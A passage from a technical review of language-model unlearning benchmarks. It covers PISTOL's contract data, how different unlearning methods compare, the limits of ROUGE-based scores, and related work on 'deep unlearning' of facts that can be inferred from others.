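In the 2025 version, Llama2 scored 0.772 on EF and 0.955 on Eq after unlearning AC with gradient ascent. After unlearning An, it scored higher on EF (0.950) than on Eq (0.744). Each contract has 20 questions, so each gap is about four answers.

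This result has fewer exceptions than the one for density. When the models unlearned AC, performance on the sales contract fell more in 14 of the 15 method-model pairs, and the KL method on Mistral produced a tie. When they unlearned An, performance on the employment contract fell more in 12 pairs. The exceptions were the KL method and NPO on Llama2, and gradient difference on Mistral.

It is less clear why the damage spreads. The questions about EF differ from those about AC only in the names and dates. A model that learns to avoid answering "What was the late payment interest rate...?" for one pair of companies may do the same for another. Qiu and colleagues attribute the effect to the type of data, but similar wording would produce the same result. A test with sales questions phrased in several ways could distinguish between these explanations.

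### Why DPO is less affected

DPO does well in most of these experiments. Its gap between AB and AC never exceeds 7.8 points, and its scores barely change with density. The researchers attribute this to DPO training the model towards answers like "I don't know" instead of using gradient ascent.

Comparing gradient difference with DPO supports the group's explanation. The two methods' printed formulas include the same training on retained facts and differ only in how they treat the forget set. On Llama2, the gap between AB and AC was 36.2 points for gradient difference and 6.5 for DPO, and gradient difference's scores rose with density on all three models.

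NPO is harder to classify. It uses gradient ascent, but its gaps between AB and AC are smaller than DPO's on every model. In the density experiment, though, on Mistral and Gemma it behaves much like gradient ascent.

DPO's advantage also depends partly on measuring gaps as differences in score rather than as ratios. On Mistral, its score for AB is 1.7 times its score for AC, the same ratio as for gradient ascent. DPO is also not robust in every setting. It failed on Mistral with three contracts, and when used to unlearn AC from Gemma, it produced the widest gap of any method between the two contract types, scoring 0.767 on EF and 0.967 on Eq.

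### Another group compares AB and AC

*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of AB and AC as part of a study of whether a model that has forgotten a fact can still use it when a user supplies it. For example, a company might want a contract removed from the model's memory but still expect the model to help when someone pastes that contract into a prompt.

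On TOFU, all six unlearning methods tested damaged this ability. With Gemma-2B-IT, a smaller relative of the Gemma model in the PISTOL paper, performance fell by 15.5% to 100%. The proposed remedy adds a term to the training objective that keeps the model's answers close to the original model's whenever the prompt contains the fact. Across three methods, this raised the average share of correct answers from 0.54 to 0.98.

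They then applied the same three methods, NPO, RMU and UNDIAL, to PISTOL. RMU pushes the model's internal activations for the forgotten text in a random direction, and UNDIAL trains the model towards altered token probabilities for that text. They had GPT-4o-mini turn PISTOL's short answers into full sentences and a second language model judge whether each response was correct. The table shows the results without the remedy, for prompts that didn't contain the answer. Lower numbers mean more forgetting.

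| Method | Word overlap: AB | Word overlap: AC | Judged correct: AB | Judged correct: AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.788 | 0.765 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 0.705 | 0.315 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| UNDIAL | 0.499 | 0.485 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that AC is easier to forget, in line with the PISTOL paper. The results for all three methods agree, but the evidence is weak. With 20 questions per contract, the judged scores differ by at most two answers. NPO removed every correct answer for both contracts, yet its overlap is still almost 0.8 because full sentences repeat words from the question.

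Only RMU shows a large gap, and damage to the model may explain part of it. When the prompt contained the correct answers, the model got none right after forgetting AC and 25% right after forgetting AB. In an example from TOFU, the same model repeated a meaningless syllable after RMU, and such output would also overlap very little with the correct answers. With the remedy, the model could again use supplied answers in 80% of cases for AC and in all cases for AB, and the gap in word overlap shrank from 0.39 to 0.19.

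## What can PISTOL's scores not show?

In the 2025 version, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their contracts are synthetic, that the data contain only text, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model has forgotten something. The last limitation matters most for interpreting the scores. They cite Thudi and colleagues (2022), who showed that in some cases nobody can verify unlearning from a model's loss alone, even with a full record of its training. Qiu and colleagues therefore used several metrics, but the Deviation Score, the paper's main basis for comparison, uses only ROUGE, a measure of word overlap.

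### Retained contracts may contain forgotten answers

The Deviation Score treats 0 as the ideal result on the forget set. The question template suggests that the right target is slightly higher, although Qiu and colleagues don't raise this problem. Two of the 20 questions about a sales contract ask for the parties' addresses. If a company has the same address in all its contracts, a model can learn A's address from A's seven other contracts and B's from B's six others. A model not trained on AB could then still answer both address questions and would score about 0.10. C has no other contract, so a model not trained on AC could answer only the question about A's address and would score about 0.05.

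The paper doesn't state whether each company keeps one address. In the test with real names, the researchers replaced a company's name and address together, which suggests that each company does.

The effect is too small to overturn the main finding. An extra 0.05 on the forget set adds at most 5 points to the Deviation Score. That could explain the five smallest gaps between AB and AC, but not the 36.2-point gap with gradient difference on Llama2, where the forget scores differed by the equivalent of about seven answers out of 20.

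The density results are safer because a model that had never seen the forgotten contract would get almost the same average score in both structures, about 0.10 in the full group of Dataset 2 and 0.09 in the chain. In the full group, both addresses appear in other contracts whichever contract the model forgets. In the chain, this is true for seven of the nine contracts, and the two at the ends each have one address that appears in another contract.

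Shared addresses also don't favour one method over another when all of them unlearn the same contract. *TULIP* (2026) uses the data this way, requiring the model to forget AC's 20 questions and keep the rest of Dataset 1.

### Some answers are easy to guess

A model can also score points by luck. If it guessed on the two shipping questions, which have only two plausible answers each, it would get one right on average and add 0.05 to its forget score. Partly correct guesses also count, so an invented address with the right street type gets credit for matching one word in three.

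A model retrained without the forgotten contract shows how much guessing contributes to the scores. Qiu and colleagues report no such model in either version, but Shen and colleagues' retrained Llama2 had a Deviation Score of 34.1. All of that came from the forget set, where the model reproduced about 34% of the words in answers it had never seen, apparently those for AB.

This changes how to read the scores for AB. DPO's Deviation Score on Llama2 was 31.6, so its forget score can't have been above 0.316. By the strict definition of unlearning, which requires a match with the retrained model, DPO had unlearned slightly too much. Much of NPO's 39.8 may be guesswork, though it looks like a failure when the target is 0.

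A fairer comparison of AB and AC would need two retrained models, one for each contract, so that a researcher could subtract the score each model gets by guessing. This is feasible because models this small take little compute to retrain.

### A refusal can hide an answer

In the 2024 version, Qiu and colleagues ask researchers who use knowledge editing to verify that the edited model has lost the old data and not just replaced its output. DPO needs the same check, because it trains a model to answer "I don't know".

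Gemma's results in the 2025 version show how far the metrics can diverge. After DPO on AB, the model reproduced only 19.3% of the words in the forgotten answers, yet its mean reciprocal rank for those answers was 0.894, where 1 would mean that every correct token still ranked first. After DPO on AC, it reproduced about 18% of the words, but the mean reciprocal rank was 0.071. Gemma had therefore forgotten both contracts about equally well if judged by its answers, even though the ranks indicate that it had lost AC and still held most of AB.

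A low word score and a high rank can occur together because a refusal only has to displace the start of an answer. Suppose an answer has ten tokens. The model ranks the correct first token 50th, but ranks each of the other nine first once it is given the tokens before them. The mean reciprocal rank is then

(1/50 + 9) / 10 ≈ 0.90

even though the model would never begin the answer on its own. Someone who supplied the opening could get the rest.

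The ranks for AB are doubtful, however, because the perfect rank for the retained answers contradicts the model's score on them. Gemma's DPO results on the Goldman Sachs contracts are similar, with a rank of 0.532 for the forgotten answers and 1 for the retained ones. The researchers may have calculated both sets of ranks from a model that had unlearned less. The ranks illustrate the risk of relying on ROUGE, but they don't prove that Gemma kept the contract.

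### The contracts don't imply one another

PISTOL's contracts share names, but their terms are random. Someone who knew all the other contracts of A and B might learn the two addresses, but could not work out what A sold to B, at what price or with what warranty. Within a contract, the total price should equal the quantity times the unit price, but the model has to forget all three numbers together because they belong to the same contract. The contracts are therefore less connected than the wording of two papers suggests. In the abstract of the 2024 version, Qiu and colleagues write that facts stored in a model are "logically connected to one another", and Peng and colleagues describe the forgotten PISTOL data as "interdependent".

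Family facts are different because some can be inferred from others. Suppose a model knows that Tom is Anna's father, that Karl is Tom's brother and that Karl is Anna's uncle. If it unlearns only the last fact, a user can still work it out by asking who Anna's father is and who Tom's brother is.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call the removal of such a fact "deep unlearning" when nobody can deduce it from what remains. In their notation, a model has deeply unlearned a fact k if

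k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K is everything the model knew, U is what it has unlearned, R is a set of rules such as "a father's brother is an uncle", and Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts under those rules. In the example, the model must forget the fact about the uncle and at least one of the other two. It doesn't matter which, so there can be several smallest sets of facts to remove. Their recall metric finds the set that the method came closest to removing and gives the share of it that is gone.

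To test this, they invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and wrote 48 rules connecting the relationships. They tried four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, on four models. The methods could remove a single target fact without much damage, but making that fact impossible to deduce from the others also erased more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

PISTOL's scores can't reveal this problem. A method could do perfectly on AB and still fail on Anna's uncle.

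### Tests on real knowledge

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* applies the same idea to facts that models learned in their original training. The researchers took 200 target facts for each model from YAGO3-10, a knowledge graph with more than a million facts, built largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata. After unlearning, they asked the model about facts up to three steps away from each target and collected those it still affirmed with enough confidence. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated from 0 to 5 how easily someone could infer the target from the collected facts. The effectiveness score is the average relative fall in this rating:

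(rating before − rating after) / rating before

In most settings, the score was at least 20% lower when the judge saw the related facts than when the test covered only the target. Some percentages exaggerate the effect because the scores were already tiny. For example, one method's score on Llama fell from 0.027 to 0.007, a 74% drop. The absolute scores are more informative. Among the runs that left at least 80% of nearby answers unchanged, the best score was 0.585, from NPO on Llama.

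The judge's inferences can also be weaker than the one about Anna's uncle. In one case, a model seemed to have forgotten that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The judge inferred this from the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. Those facts make the answer a good guess but don't prove it. Allowing for such clues is realistic, since someone trying to recover a secret would use them too, but it makes the result depend on the judge. The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on 50 targets.

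*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tests models without a judge, using questions that need more than one fact. The facts come from Wikidata and from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday knowledge. During unlearning, the model is given only the direct question about a target. The test adds rephrased questions, inverse questions (which start from the answer and ask for the subject) and questions that require two or three steps. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B on Wikidata facts. In the three forgetting columns, 1 means none of the correct answer remains. In the last column, 1 means the model kept all the unrelated facts.

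| Method | Direct | Inverse | Several steps | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.253 | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.985 | 0.322 | 0.778 | 0.834 |
| NPO | 0.992 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.717 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 |

Gradient ascent removed almost every direct answer, but Mistral then answered the inverse questions slightly better than before. A test with only direct questions would not have shown this. The high scores on multi-step questions are weaker evidence of unlearning than they seem, because the model already got more than half of those questions wrong before unlearning.

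NEDS is the paper's own method. It applies NPO to the target and trains the model on ten related facts so that it retains them. It did better than NPO on Llama-3-8B, where NPO scored only 0.635 on direct questions and 0.209 on inverse ones. On Mistral, NPO matched NEDS on multi-step questions and beat it on inverse ones.

Every PISTOL question concerns one contract, so none requires the model to combine facts from two. Dahal and colleagues include PISTOL among the benchmarks that look mainly "at the sentence level", which is accurate for its questions but unfair to its data, because PISTOL starts from a graph. Elsewhere in the paper, they call their own benchmark complementary to PISTOL. The existing graph would allow questions that combine contracts. For example, E employs q and trades with F, so a tester could ask what goods q's employer traded with F, without naming E.

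Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, also unlearn the supporting facts. They use relationships from the Harry Potter novels. A model that no longer states that Ron and Ginny are siblings may still know that they have the same parents. For each of 100 target facts, the researchers search the model for routes by which someone could deduce it. They then choose a set of facts to remove that breaks every route they found, keeping the model's total confidence in the removed facts as low as possible (a minimum cut, in mathematical terms). The method therefore tends to spare what the model knows best.

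They tested this on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, which are much larger and newer than the models in the PISTOL experiments. The table shows the results with gradient ascent. Effectiveness measures how much unlearning weakened the routes to the targets.

| Model | Facts unlearned | Effectiveness | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
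| Qwen | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| Qwen | Targets and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Gemma | Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Gemma | Targets and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma | Targets and minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

Gemma got a perfect score after it had stopped working, because wrong answers count as forgotten. The minimum cut avoided this collapse but left many of the routes usable. The comparison also favours the new method, because the method trains the model to forget some of the supporting facts that the score checks.

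On Qwen, unlearning only the targets weakened the routes by about 80%, although the training never included the supporting facts as such. Some targets may have supported others, or the damage may have spread to related facts, which is the kind of side effect PISTOL was designed to study. When the researchers used LoRA instead of updating all the weights, the effect almost disappeared. Scores for the five methods ranged from −0.643 to 0.109, where a negative score means the model became more confident in the supporting facts.

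### The advantage of an invented graph

Researchers who study real knowledge can't be sure they have found every route to a fact. On Gemma, Wang and colleagues' search found 1,376 valid routes, while a reference graph built from the novels contained 2,794 that the model knew. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* uses YAGO3-10 to choose which related facts to ask about, so it can miss connections absent from that graph. A fact that seems to have been removed may still be deducible from something the researchers never checked.

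PISTOL avoids this uncertainty because researchers choose every link and the random names rule out any knowledge from original training. Researchers can therefore compare contracts by their number of links, which would be very hard with real companies.

A benchmark can have that control and still include deducible facts. Wu and colleagues also invented their data, partly because real knowledge bases were too incomplete. Some, for example, recorded that one country borders another but not the reverse. The invented families have a known graph and known rules, so a researcher can list what follows from the facts that remain.
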